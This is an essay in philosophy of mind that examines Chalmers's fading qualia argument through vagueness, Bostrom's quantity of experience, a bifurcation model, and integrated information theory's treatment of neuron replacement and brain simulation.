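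Many defenders of biological views can't easily accept holism, though. Block, probably the most prominent of them, favours a local theory of visual experience much like Lamme's, and local theories fit badly with holism. Mogensen points out that local theories also cast doubt on the premise about introspection, so rejecting holism because of them doesn't rescue the fading qualia argument. He allows that there may be other grounds for rejecting holism. Lee has argued against it without relying on a local theory, but Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to avoid Lee's objections.

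### Whether experience can have borderline cases

Many philosophers can't make sense of borderline consciousness. A review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the usual intuition that faint consciousness is still definitely consciousness, just as a dim light is still definitely a light.

*Vagueness and Zombies* (Simon 2016) turns this intuition into an argument. Simon grants that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle, but denies that it can be vague whether someone is having an experience. He argues that every borderline case has a description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. If you learn that Al is five foot ten, you can see why he is a borderline case of a tall man. But no physical description could do this for "conscious". However much you learn about a creature's brain, you can still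 conceive of a creature with the same brain and no experience, so the description doesn't show you that the case is borderline. Familiar examples such as drifting off to sleep don't show that consciousness has borderline cases either, because they are all compatible with a sharp cut-off. Simon could say that Joe's being half silicon shows why he is a borderline case of having a brain, but doesn't show why he would be a borderline case of having a headache.

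Michael Antony had made a similar argument. As Schwitzgebel (2023) explains in *Borderline consciousness*, Antony thinks that understanding a vague concept requires being able to imagine a series of cases in which some feature gradually changes, from clear non-examples to clear examples. For baldness, the feature is the amount of hair. He thinks consciousness has no such feature, because having a point of view already implies being conscious, and physical features such as the number of neurons aren't part of the concept, which materialists and dualists share. Simon builds on this argument but thinks Antony's requirement is either too weak to exclude consciousness or so strong that even "bald" might fail it.

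Michael Tye argues that consciousness must be vague if it is physical, because brain states and functional architectures are vague, but also that it can't be vague, because we can't conceive of a borderline case. He tries to reconcile these claims by proposing that all matter has a basic property, *consciousness\**, that is never vague. A creature is conscious when matter with this property is arranged in the right way, and it can be vague whether the arrangement is right. Schwitzgebel objects that this adds a new fundamental property to nature to satisfy a demand we should drop, namely that borderline cases be conceivable.

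Schwitzgebel argues for borderline cases by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, or there are borderline cases. Few people would accept either of the first two. A sharp line would mean that one species of toad could be conscious while a nearly identical species was not. A sharp line also fits poorly with evolution. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, notes that complex new traits don't appear all at once, and infers that experience must have arisen gradually if materialism is true.

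Schwitzgebel considers two forms a sharp line could take, which closely match sudden loss and fading. In the first, rich experience appears all at once. But animals, infants and people waking up show no matching jump in what they can do, so experience would have to change enormously while almost nothing else changed. In the second, only a speck of experience appears at first. Some creature with fairly complex senses would then have only that speck, which seems odd even for a lizard. Joe near the end of a fade would be a much more extreme case, because he would have all of Dave's abilities but only a speck of his experience.

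Schwitzgebel thinks people fail to conceive of borderline experience because they try to imagine what it would be like, when by definition there is nothing it is determinately like. He compares them to a pupil who rejects imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3*i* sheep. He thinks Antony and Simon show, at most, that our concept of consciousness is incomplete, as people's concepts of gold and life were in 1500. He adds that Hall has criticized the same two arguments on different grounds, mainly the logic of vagueness.

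Schwitzgebel has the stronger argument if experience is physical, since physical boundaries that look sharp from a distance are rarely sharp up close. But borderline consciousness in snails wouldn't show that Joe is a borderline case. Snails differ from us in what they can do, whereas Joe functions as Dave does, so someone could accept that snails are borderline and still think Joe is fully conscious.

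Joe is a borderline case only on the assumption that experience is brain activity, which the fading qualia argument is meant to refute. Mogensen can assume this because he is defending the biological view against an objection, not trying to prove it. If his reply works, someone can hold the biological view and still accept that introspection is accurate, but they need some other reason to believe the view.

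### Hidden sharp borders

*Epistemicists* think that vague words have exact borders which we can't discover. On their view, a pile becomes a heap at an exact number of grains, and Dave's brain stops being a brain when one particular neuron is replaced. If experience is brain activity, his vivid experience disappears when that neuron is replaced, which is the sudden loss that Chalmers finds implausible.

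Mogensen thinks an epistemicist can accept this without embarrassment. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over down a page, pressing less hard each time until the pencil leaves no mark, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright in the last line as in the first. The sentence's meaning stays the same until there is no sentence left.

Experiences also represent things, such as a red jersey or a noisy crowd. Mogensen suggests that whatever does the representing could degrade without the jersey seeming any less red. Joe wouldn't notice the degradation, because introspection mostly tells us what our experiences represent. If you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, for example, you usually end up attending to the sky. So Joe would be right that his experience is of bright red, and would overlook only something that people can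 rarely detect.

The example shows that gradual change can end something all at once, without a jump in any law of nature. It is less clear what would make an experience "faint". Faint writing does its job less well because it is harder to read, but Joe's chips do the neurons' job perfectly. Headaches are also a harder case than jerseys, because how much a headache hurts seems to be a feature of the experience itself, and about the easiest one to notice. Some philosophers think that even pain consists in what an experience represents, perhaps damage to the body, so they can apply the handwriting example to Joe's headache too. Others will need a different explanation of why he doesn't notice that it hurts less.

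### Less of the same experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, had already proposed that experience could diminish without seeming any different. He first argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not a single shared one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone might be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed in a distant galaxy.

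Bostrom then assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building one from unreliable parts. A logic gate meant to output 1 only when both its inputs are 1 might be right 99 per cent of the time. Very occasionally, a computer made of such gates would by luck go through exactly the same steps as a reliable one. If we keep making the gates less reliable, the machine eventually produces random outputs and matches the program only by coincidence. Since there is no obvious point at which a whole mind would disappear, Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience falls smoothly. A machine might have 0.85 of a mind, for example. Its pains would feel the same as anyone else's, but there would be less pain, in the sense that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people do.

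If replacing neurons had this effect, Joe would have an experience just like Dave's, but a smaller quantity of it. What his experience is like wouldn't change, so he would have no such change to notice. Bostrom concludes that this undercuts the fading qualia argument, but he doesn't claim that it disproves organizational invariance.

Mogensen objects that we also need to know what happens at the end of the series. If the quality of the experience survives every reduction in quantity, Robot has the experience too and is conscious. If the quality survives until the final step and then disappears, that is sudden loss, which Bostrom doesn't try to defend. This objection seems too quick, because if the quantity shrinks smoothly towards zero, the final step removes only a minute fraction of one experience, and no magnitude changes suddenly. In the handwriting example, too, the full content remains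 until the last step while an underlying quantity gradually declines.

More seriously, Bostrom's proposal gives no reason why chips would reduce the quantity of experience. In his examples, the quantity falls because a computer's parts become unreliable or because its circuits are only partly separated into two copies. Dave's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace and are connected in the same way. Bostrom's working assumption is that a computer running the right program is conscious, so Robot could well have a whole mind. Using his idea against organizational invariance would require an added rule that the quantity of experience depends on the number of neurons, and some evidence for that rule.

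### A model of sudden loss

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden loss with an idea from the mathematics of changing systems. Many systems spend most of their time near a stable state, to which they return after a small disturbance. An extremely small change in conditions can eliminate a stable state, and the system then moves to a different one. As Mogensen reports, they illustrate this with an equation in which H is the vividness of a person's experience and L corresponds to the number of active neurons:

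dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

The left-hand side is the rate at which vividness changes. L can be negative, so we should think of it as a score that goes down as chips replace neurons, and not as the literal number of neurons. Vividness stays constant when the right-hand side is zero. That is always true when H = 0. To find the other steady values, divide by H and solve for H²:

L + H² − H⁴ = 0, so H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

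The plus sign gives a stable, vivid state. When L is between −1/4 and 0, the minus sign gives a tipping point. H moves to the vivid state if it starts above this point and falls to zero if it starts below. When L is less than −1/4, the formula has no real solution because 1 + 4L is negative.

| L | Vivid state (H) | Tipping point (H) | Is H = 0 stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.22 | none | no |
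| 0.10 | 1.04 | none | no |
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 | yes |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 | yes |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | yes |
| −0.30 | none | none | yes |

As the surgeons replace neurons, L falls and H follows the vivid state down the table. At L = −0.25, the vivid state and the tipping point meet at an H of about 0.71. Even the smallest further reduction in L removes both, leaving zero as the only steady value, so H falls to zero.

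Putting the neurons back doesn't immediately reverse this. If the surgeons raise L to −0.10, the vivid state exists again, but H stays at zero. When H is very small, H³ and H⁵ are negligible, so dH/dt is roughly LH, and any small amount of experience dies away as long as L is negative. Once L rises above 0, even a tiny amount grows until H is about 1.

Two patients could therefore have the same neurons and chips, with L at −0.10 in both, but one would have vivid experience and the other none, because one was on the way down and the other on the way back. If they were physically identical, their present experience would depend on their past without any physical trace of it, which is hard to believe. If they differed physically, that difference would explain why only one had experience, and Sebastián and Martínez would need to say what it was.

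Mogensen has other objections. Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness follows an equation like this one, and say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. H also still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero, as Chalmers said would happen in any system of this kind. The equation doesn't specify a unit of time, so we can't tell whether the fall would take a millisecond or a month.

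The equation implies that a smaller final step makes the fall slower. If L stops a small distance *d* below −0.25, H stays near 0.71 for about π/√*d* units of time, which is about 31 units if *d* is a hundredth and over 3,000 if *d* is a millionth. Replacing one neuron out of billions would therefore make the fall start extremely slowly, and the patient would have reduced experience during that time, just like Joe.

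In the model, a given value of H can abruptly become stable or unstable. Mogensen doubts that stability is a magnitude. If it isn't, a jump in stability isn't a counterexample to the claim that magnitudes in nature depend continuously on one another. One could propose that a person is conscious only while some variable is at a stable value, but that variable couldn't be vividness. Anyone whose experience has any vividness is conscious, whether or not the vividness is about to change.

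The model also includes a lot of ordinary fading. If Dave starts at L = 0.75, his vividness drops from 1.22 to 0.71 before he reaches the cliff, a loss of more than 40 per cent. Sebastián and Martínez would still have to explain how he could fail to notice that loss, unless they chose an equation that is flatter near the cliff. A better defence of sudden loss would start from a theory of consciousness that gives independent reasons to expect a jump. Integrated information theory is a candidate because the set of parts it identifies as conscious can change abruptly.

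## What integrated information theory says happens as neurons are replaced

Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies an experience with a physical cause-effect structure, so its defenders could in principle work out what Joe feels without relying on his reports or anyone's intuitions about him. They would look for the parts of his brain that form a single causal whole and then work out that whole's structure.

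According to IIT, two ways of replacing neurons could have very different results. With *in-place replacement*, each chip sits where its neuron was, and the physical wiring between the parts stays. With *remote simulation*, an ordinary computer linked to the brain takes over the work of the neurons and their connections. Chalmers's argument covers both methods because both preserve functional organization.

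### From experience to cause and effect

In *Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Tononi and Boly start from experience rather than from the brain. They list five features they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for its own subject, it is specific, it is unified, it has definite borders, and it has a structure. Tononi and Koch illustrate unity with the word "HONEYMOON". Someone who sees it on a page has one experience of the whole word, not separate experiences of "HONEY" and "MOON".

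The physical basis of an experience must then have five matching features. "Physical" here means having *cause-effect power*, the ability to affect things and be affected. Scientists could measure this power by putting a system's parts into different states and observing what follows.

In the three-part system from the first section, B comes on only if A and C were both on, and C comes on if exactly one of A and B was on. If C is off now, A and B must have been both on or both off one tick ago, and B will be off at the next tick whatever A is doing. C's state therefore limits the system's possible past and future states. This power is *intrinsic* because the system has it over itself. C's effect on the lamp doesn't count because the lamp is outside the system. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) explains that when researchers assess a set of parts, they treat everything outside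 it as a fixed background.

The system must also be irreducible. Researchers divide it in every permitted way and calculate how much of its cause-effect power each division would destroy. The division that destroys the least determines *φs*, which measures how irreducible the system is. If some division destroys nothing, φs is zero, and the system is not a whole beyond its parts. In Tononi and Koch's analysis, A, B and C form an irreducible whole when A is on and the other two are off, as they were at tick 4.

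A brain contains countless overlapping sets of neurons, and many of them are irreducible to some degree. IIT's *exclusion* rule is that only the set with the highest φs, called a *complex*, has an experience. The search for the highest φs then repeats among the remaining parts, so complexes never overlap. Two people in conversation form a weakly irreducible system, but each of their brains contains a far more irreducible one, so under this rule each person has an experience and the pair does not.

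Exclusion also applies to the scale of description. The same brain can be described as molecules that change over nanoseconds or as neurons that change over tenths of a second. Only the scale, or *grain*, with the highest φs counts, and Tononi and Koch think that for human consciousness this is probably the neuron over about 100 milliseconds.

While φs determines which parts are conscious, *Φ* measures how much experience they have. To find it, researchers go through every subset of the complex's units and work out which cause and effect within the complex that subset specifies. Irreducible subsets contribute *distinctions*, and overlaps between distinctions are *relations*. Φ is the total irreducibility of all the distinctions and relations, and the pattern they form corresponds to what the experience is like. (In 2015, Tononi and Koch were using an earlier version of the theory in which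 Φ did both jobs.)

Researchers measure both quantities in *ibits*, short for intrinsic bits. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, define an ibit as the informativeness of a particular transition, in bits, weighted by the transition's probability. For an effect, this comes to:

p × log₂(p ÷ p₀)

Here p is the probability of some next state given the system's present state, and p₀ is that next state's probability if the present state could have been anything. If the present state raises the probability from a quarter to a half, the result is 0.5 × log₂2, or 0.5 ibits. If it makes the next state certain, the result is 1 × log₂4, or 2 ibits. An ibit measures how strongly a system constrains itself, rather than how much an observer's uncertainty falls, as an ordinary bit does.

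### The same lamp without the loops

In the system of A, B and C, all three parts affect one another. A simpler device, with five relays in a row, can produce the same flashes. The button starts the first relay, and each of the others copies the one before it a tick later. The lamp is connected to relays 1, 2 and 5, so after one press it shines at ticks 1, 2 and 5 and stays dark at ticks 3, 4 and 6, as the original lamp did.

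Signals in the row travel only one way, so relay 1 can affect relay 5 but not the reverse. This makes the row a *feed-forward* network. Such a network has a Φ of zero because, as Tononi and Koch explain, its causes and effects lie outside it, so as a whole it has no power over itself.

The match ends after tick 6, when the original lamp keeps blinking forever but the relays become inactive. A longer row would match the original for longer, and extra gates could handle repeated presses. In general, a feed-forward network can approximate what any network with feedback does over a limited number of steps, though it usually needs many more parts. Tononi and Koch infer that a feed-forward system could behave exactly like a person for a limited time and be a "perfect" zombie. Critics of IIT base an objection called the unfolding argument on such pairs of networks, one with feedback and one without.

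Networks of the same size can differ enormously in Φ. Chandaria and colleagues compare two networks of six on-off units each. One is mostly feed-forward and has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, while the other, a varied lattice with many feedback connections, has a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

Chalmers could agree that the row of relays feels nothing, because, like the clockwork timer in the first section, it isn't a functional isomorph of the original. IIT conflicts with his principle of organizational invariance only if it implies that a system that copies both the original's output and the relations among its parts has no experience.

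### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked through a much closer example in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They designed a very basic computer to simulate a target system of four directly connected on-off units, P, Q, R and S, and then applied IIT to both.

The computer has 117 units. Four registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the simulated state of the target. Other registers hold the program, which encodes the target's rules. A selecting circuit called a multiplexer combines the current state with the rules to find the next state, and a clock controls when the four registers update. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues report in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* that the computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target. Apart from this delay, the two systems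 go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | 6 ibits or less in each complex |

The computer as a whole has a φs of zero, so no single subject has the simulated system's experience. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the computer's bottlenecks, the few shared components through which most causal influence has to pass. The small Φ values shouldn't be added up, since each belongs to a separate complex.

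Treating larger pieces of the computer, such as whole registers, as single units didn't recover the target's structure either. The pieces that count as units under IIT don't correspond to the units of the simulated system, and the bottlenecks remain.

When Findlay and colleagues had the computer simulate a different four-unit system, the computer's cause-effect structures stayed small and simple, even though the new target's structure was very different from the old one's. A program is a pattern of on and off states in some of the registers. Loading a new one changes those states but adds no connections, so the machine breaks up in much the same way whatever it is simulating. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) makes the same point about computers generally, and adds that a simulation has no causal structure of its own because it is only virtual.

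A functionalist will reply that the simulated units do affect one another. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) separates prediction from causation with two identical chains of dominoes that start to fall at the same moment. The fall of a domino in one chain predicts what will happen in both, but it causes only its own chain to continue. Unlike the two chains, the registers do influence one another. If someone changed Q′ by hand, any simulated unit that depends on Q would respond at the next simulated step, just as it would in the target. This influence is real, although it passes through the multiplexer and its timing depends on the clock.

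Chandaria and colleagues class the target and the computer as equivalent only in behaviour, because the two reach their outputs in different ways. The two systems seem more alike than that by Chalmers's definition of a functional isomorph. The four registers depend on one another according to the target's rules, much as the clerk's paper slips did, and Chalmers was willing to count the slips as preserving functional organization. If he is right, the computer is a functional isomorph of the target, and IIT and organizational invariance can't both be true.

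The exact figures apply to one tiny computer. Marshall and colleagues argue that engineers could enlarge the design to simulate any system, and that it would still fragment. This is plausible for machines with a similar bottleneck, but they infer it from the design and do not calculate it for a modern processor. Findlay and colleagues say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in a brain without replicating its experience. Tononi and Boly are more confident, and write that IIT's postulates can already prove that present-day computers would not share our experience even if they could do everything we do.

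### Chips wired like neurons

IIT still allows that silicon could feel. *Neuromorphic* hardware has physical circuits that imitate the brain's, instead of running a program that describes them, and Tononi and Koch see no reason why it "could not approximate, one day, our level of consciousness". *What we are is more than what we do* goes further, saying that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met all of IIT's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's.

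Suppose surgeons replace the first of Dave's neurons with a chip that exchanges the same signals with the same cells. The calculation of φs and Φ uses only how the units' states affect one another. If the chip counts as a unit and responds with the same probabilities as the neuron did, every number in the calculation stays the same. The same is true of each later replacement. Halfway through, Joe has a single complex made up of neurons and chips, and his headache throbs as much as Dave's. At the end, Robot's complex consists entirely of chips, and it has the headache too.

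In this version of the thought experiment, IIT leads to the same conclusion as Chalmers's argument, but this depends on the assumption that each chip counts as a unit.

A neuron is made of many molecules, and a chip of many transistors. IIT researchers call a unit built from smaller ones a *macro unit*, but not every collection of parts qualifies. Marshall and colleagues require a macro unit to have cause-effect power that is intrinsic, specific, irreducible and definite, with some adjustments for its role as a component. Otherwise, they say, a complex with those properties would be made of components that lack them.

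A chip that does a neuron's job may not meet this requirement. Chalmers's chips convert incoming signals to digital form and compute on them, so each could be a small stored-program computer running a model of one neuron. The 117-unit computer shows that such a device can copy a function perfectly and still break up into smaller complexes. If Dave's chips are like that, his complex loses a unit each time the surgeons install one. The wires between the chips would still follow the old routes, but they would no longer connect anything that IIT counts as a unit. An analogue circuit with plenty of internal feedback would be more likely to meet the requirement.

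A replacement chip could also be too integrated. If it contained a circuit with a higher φs than the brain around it, that circuit would form its own complex, and exclusion would remove it from Dave's complex. A good replacement therefore has to form a single unit that is no more irreducible than the whole it belongs to. Neurons presumably meet this requirement, if IIT's defenders are right about the brain.

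Marshall and colleagues also say that indeterminism is essential, because a system must give itself a range of alternative states to have intrinsic power. Engineers design ordinary digital chips to do the same thing every time. A program that generates pseudo-random numbers is still deterministic, so the chips might need a source of physical noise. P, Q, R and S are also deterministic, according to Chandaria and colleagues, so applying the indeterminism requirement strictly might change the figure of 391.25 ibits.

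Nobody yet knows what cause-effect structure a neuromorphic system would have. Marshall and colleagues plan to model one while it simulates a target. They say it might have no meaningful cause-effect structure, a rich one that matches the target's, or a rich one unrelated to what it simulates. In the third case, Dave's replacement would cheer at the basketball game while having vivid experiences unrelated to basketball.

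### Moving the neurons into a computer

IIT may allow experience to survive in-place replacement, so a critic who wants to use fading qualia against the theory has to change the thought experiment, as Shanahan deliberately does. In his version, tiny robots attach to each neuron. At first they take over the neuron's communication by sending its input signals to an external computer, which simulates the neuron, and passing the computer's output to the other cells. When two connected neurons are both in the computer, the connection between them moves there too. The robots therefore have less to do as more of the brain becomes software.

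*The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) describes a similar setup. The robots keep the parts that act on neighbouring neurons, but a digital computer does the robots' calculations and communicates with them by radio. The computer has the standard *von Neumann* design, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from memory, and it runs a feed-forward program.

The physical connections disappear faster than the neurons do. If Shanahan's robots replace neurons in random order, the chance that both ends of a connection are still biological is the square of the share of neurons that remain.

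| Neurons replaced | Both ends biological | One end simulated | Both ends simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Halfway through, Joe has half of his neurons but only a quarter of the original direct connections between neurons. Many of the other connections now run from a neuron to a radio link. The signals still arrive on time, so the surviving neurons fire exactly as they would have in Dave.

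Under IIT, signals that take this detour count little towards integration. Tononi and Koch discuss loops in the ordinary brain that leave the cortex, pass through deeper structures and return. Such loops can influence what someone experiences without being part of the complex. If the computer is outside Joe's complex, signals that pass through it and return might likewise affect the remaining neurons, but they wouldn't help to bind those neurons into a whole.

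Cerullo concludes that the hybrid of neurons and robots has zero Φ, and that the subject would therefore have fading qualia. The claim of zero Φ is too strong for the early stages, because a complex doesn't have to include every working part of Joe's head, and the remaining neurons could still form one with a high Φ. If Φ were zero as soon as the hybrid existed, experience would vanish at once instead of fading. A feed-forward program isn't enough to show that Φ is zero either, since IIT applies to the hardware. The 117-unit computer has a φs of zero as a whole but still contains 24 small complexes.

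He also says that the subject would be aware of the fading but unable to report it, like Searle's trapped patient and unlike Joe, who notices nothing. But IIT alone doesn't imply that the subject would notice the fading as the complex shrinks.

### Fading, shrinking and splitting

Shanahan infers that Tononi and Koch favour gradual fading, which he says "follows directly" from their argument. As the share of simulated neurons rises, he writes, Φ falls little by little until it is negligible. Tononi and Koch's paper doesn't mention replacing neurons one at a time, and neither they nor Albantakis appears to have said in print that experience would fade during such a replacement.

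Tononi and Koch compare only a brain and a computer running a finished simulation, so we can't safely infer from their comparison what happens in between, as neurons are replaced. Their paper also contains an example in which a tiny physical change has a sudden and drastic effect.

About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if these fibres gradually became less effective, at some point a minimal further change would split one experience into two. This would happen when the whole brain became less irreducible than its hemispheres are on their own.

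To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the whole brain has a φs of 10, the left hemisphere alone has 6 and the right hemisphere alone has 5. As the fibres weaken, the value for the whole brain falls smoothly. At 6.1, the whole brain is still the complex, and there is one subject. At 5.9, the left hemisphere has the highest value and becomes a complex. The whole brain is excluded because it overlaps with the left hemisphere, so the right hemisphere forms its own complex and there are now two subjects.

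Remote simulation could have the same effect without weakening any signals. If the surgeons replaced the neurons whose fibres link the hemispheres with a simulation on an external computer, each hemisphere would receive the same messages as before. Joe would chat about the game just as Dave would. But the direct physical links would be gone, and IIT implies that there could be two subjects in his head, neither of which could report this.

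Chalmers thinks sudden loss of consciousness would need a jump in the basic laws. Under IIT, the φs of each set of neurons changes without jumping, and the only abrupt change is in which set has the highest value. Similarly, erosion can slowly lower the tallest mountain in a range until another is taller. IIT therefore offers a reason for sudden change that Sebastián and Martínez's equation lacked.

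Φ, unlike φs, may well jump at that point. The number of possible distinctions depends on the number of nonempty subsets of units, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for a complex of *n* units. A complex of 20 units has 1,048,575 such subsets, but if it splits into two complexes of 10, each has only 1,023. Not every subset contributes a distinction, but a split can still destroy most of the structure while φs barely changes. The numbers would be far larger in a brain.

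All of this, including the jump in Joe's case, depends on the exclusion rule, which Cerullo thinks is unjustified. Even if we have only one experience at a time, he argues, that doesn't rule out our brains being part of some larger conscious entity, and he asks how we could ever know whether they were.

Random remote replacement might also cause some ordinary fading and then a collapse, as in a small simulation that Tononi and Koch use to illustrate what happens when consciousness fades. In the simulation, noise gradually weakens the connections between "cortical" areas. The Φ of the main complex first declines, and then the complex breaks into five small ones. Each has a Φ of 0.19, while the larger system they form has only 0.03 and so isn't a complex.

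If the surgeons work through the brain region by region, the complex might simply shrink, and the order would matter a great deal. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Its circuits work largely independently of one another, and people who lose most of it don't complain of any loss of consciousness. IIT's defenders infer that it lies outside the main complex. If they are right, the surgeons could move the entire cerebellum to a remote computer, replacing 80 per cent of Dave's neurons, and his headache would be just as bad. Replacement would start to affect his experience when they reached the rear part of the cortex, where Marshall and colleagues expect to find most of what supports experience.

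### Less experience or different experience

Φ measures the total richness of a structure, so it can fall when the structure loses a part and the rest survives. A fall in Φ therefore doesn't have to turn Joe's experience into the dimmer copy of Dave's that Chalmers describes.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes how IIT accounts for particular contents of experience. For example, the feeling that visual space is spread out comes from neurons connected in a grid, and the feeling that time flows comes from grids whose connections run in one direction. If the surgeons moved the first kind of grid to a computer and left the rest of the complex alone, Joe might lose the spread-out visual scene altogether but still hear the crowd. His Φ would fall, but nothing in his experience would have to become fainter. The remaining contents might also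 change, because their relations to the visual scene would be gone.

IIT also implies that these changes could happen while the surviving neurons kept firing as usual. According to Albantakis, changing the connections within the complex should change experience even if no activity changes, and researchers can test this in people. A neuron doesn't have to fire to contribute. A silent neuron that could have fired still limits the possible pasts and futures of the complex, while a disabled one does not. So moving a silent neuron to the computer could change what Joe feels, even while neither the neuron nor its replacement was sending a signal.

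This leaves IIT's defenders with the kind of patient that Mogensen's reply was supposed to avoid. On his account, Joe can't definitely hear the game while definitely not seeing it, and halfway through the series it is indeterminate whether he has any experience. IIT allows Joe to hear without seeing but rules out the indeterminacy, because a given set of units either is a complex or isn't, and Tononi and Boly regard an indefinite experience as inconceivable. According to IIT, Joe could therefore hear the crowd, see nothing and sincerely praise the players' red shirts, provided the surgeons use remote simulation and start with the visual areas.

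### Nobody has done the calculation

No one has calculated Φ for a human brain, let alone for a series of brains with more and more neurons replaced. Albantakis explains that Φ can be calculated exactly only for very small networks, because the numbers of states, subsystems and divisions grow exponentially with the number of units. IIT's toy models typically have three to six units.

Even 117 on-off units have 2¹¹⁷ possible states, or about 1.7 × 10³⁵. Findlay and colleagues could analyse their computer only because its bottlenecks allowed mathematical shortcuts. Marshall and colleagues point out that neuromorphic hardware lacks those bottlenecks, which makes it a promising candidate for consciousness but also makes its φs very hard to compute. For a biological brain, researchers would first need to find out by experiment how every unit's state affects every other's.

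Shanahan's smooth decline and the sudden splits are therefore both predictions about the general shape of a result that nobody has obtained. A smaller version of the calculation might be feasible. The published example gives values for P, Q, R and S wired directly together and for a computer that simulates all four, but not for the hybrids with one, two or three of the units moved into the computer. Calculating the complexes in those three hybrids would show whether Φ fades or jumps in at least one case.

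## Whether integrated information theory can accept fading experience

If IIT is right about remote simulation, moving Dave's neurons into an ordinary computer takes away his experience while he goes on cheering and complaining. Chalmers treats such a result as a reason to reject a theory. A defender of IIT can accept it, since Joe's error is implausible but not inconceivable.

But if IIT's defenders accept that someone could lose an experience and go on making the same judgements about it, it is less clear why anyone's judgements about their experience deserve trust, even if they have never had surgery. This matters for IIT because its defenders think that we know with certainty that we are conscious, and they build the theory on features of experience that they find by introspection.

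### Tononi and his twin

Shanahan imagines that the patient is Giulio Tononi, and that the robots move his brain into an external computer without his knowledge. The result, Twin Tononi, behaves just as Tononi would have. He defends IIT, argues that simulated brains feel nothing, and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a brain scan revealing that his biological neurons are inactive and that a simulation is producing everything he says.

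The twin can doubt the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his opposition to functionalism. The scan is accurate, so doubting it would be a mistake. He is unlikely to deny his own consciousness, which Tononi and Koch call "the one fact I am absolutely certain of". Shanahan concludes that the twin would have to give up his opposition to functionalism. The real Tononi would then have to say that the twin was a zombie and wrong about himself.

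The twin's change of mind is poor evidence against IIT, though, because he says whatever Tononi would say in his place. If a prankster used a forged scan to convince the real Tononi of the same thing, he would presumably retract his theory too, although his brain would not have changed. As in the audience problem, the retraction shows how people react to such news, not whether the twin is conscious.

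Someone who still had a headache after learning for certain that their brain was a digital simulation would have excellent evidence that IIT was false. They couldn't share this evidence with anyone else, because a zombie upload would report the same discovery in the same words.

### The $10,000 offer

Shanahan next supposes that the procedure is reversible. A switch stops the simulated neurons and reactivates the dormant biological ones, with their connections adjusted to match any changes in the simulation. Someone turns Tononi into his twin, tortures the twin, and switches him back. If IIT is right, the twin feels nothing, even as he screams and begs for mercy. Yet the restored Tononi remembers agony and complains about it.

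Tononi could still stand by his theory and say that he never felt the pain he seems to remember, but that the memories are horrible in themselves. So Shanahan imagines offering him $10,000 to go through the procedure again, and promising to wipe the torture from the digital brain's memory before switching back. If IIT is right, Tononi would feel no pain and have no false memory of it. Shanahan guesses that even the most dedicated and impoverished adherent of the theory would refuse.

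He is probably right, but a person can believe IIT and still refuse. Suppose Tononi would want a million dollars to undergo real torture that he would later forget. He should refuse $10,000 unless he thinks the chance that the twin feels the pain is below 1 per cent (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000). Someone 98 per cent sure of IIT should turn the money down. The offer is more awkward for Tononi and Boly, who think IIT can already prove the point.

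### What makes people say they are conscious

Shanahan's more serious objection concerns self-knowledge. He argues that if you know you are conscious, your consciousness must help cause your claim that you are. According to IIT, you are conscious because your brain has high Φ, so high Φ must help cause the claim.

Shanahan describes a system that would meet this condition. It can calculate the Φ of any system, including itself. If it were made of neurons, it would find a high value and declare itself conscious, but if it were rebuilt from equivalent digital parts, it would find a low value and declare itself unconscious. People, by contrast, don't need to analyse a scan of their own brain before saying that they are conscious. Tononi and his twin make the same claim through matching chains of cause and effect, and the amount of Φ plays no part in either chain. Shanahan therefore finds it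 hard to see why Tononi's claim is any more justified than his twin's.

Defenders of IIT can answer part of this. The complex of neurons in Tononi's head causes his speech, while Φ is only a measure and causes nothing. IIT identifies his experience with that complex's cause-effect structure, so his experience helps to produce his words. The twin's words come from hardware that forms no large complex, so no such experience helps to produce them.

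This gives Tononi's claim the right cause, but he would have made the same claim without the experience. Similarly, if a smoke alarm also responds to steam, nobody can tell from the noise alone that there is a fire, even when a fire set it off. The alarm is still reliable in a house that never has steam. A defender of IIT can likewise say that people's claims to be conscious are reliable because nobody has yet lost a complex while all the signals in their brain stayed the same. This defense is reasonable, but asking people whether they are conscious could never confirm it.

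Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, develop the problem into what they call the paradox of certainty. IIT starts from the certainty that one's own experience exists. But if IIT is true, our judgements about our experience can fail to match it, so any of us might be a deluded zombie. We then can't be certain that we are conscious, and the theory loses its starting point. They argue that if IIT is true, we therefore have no reason to believe it.

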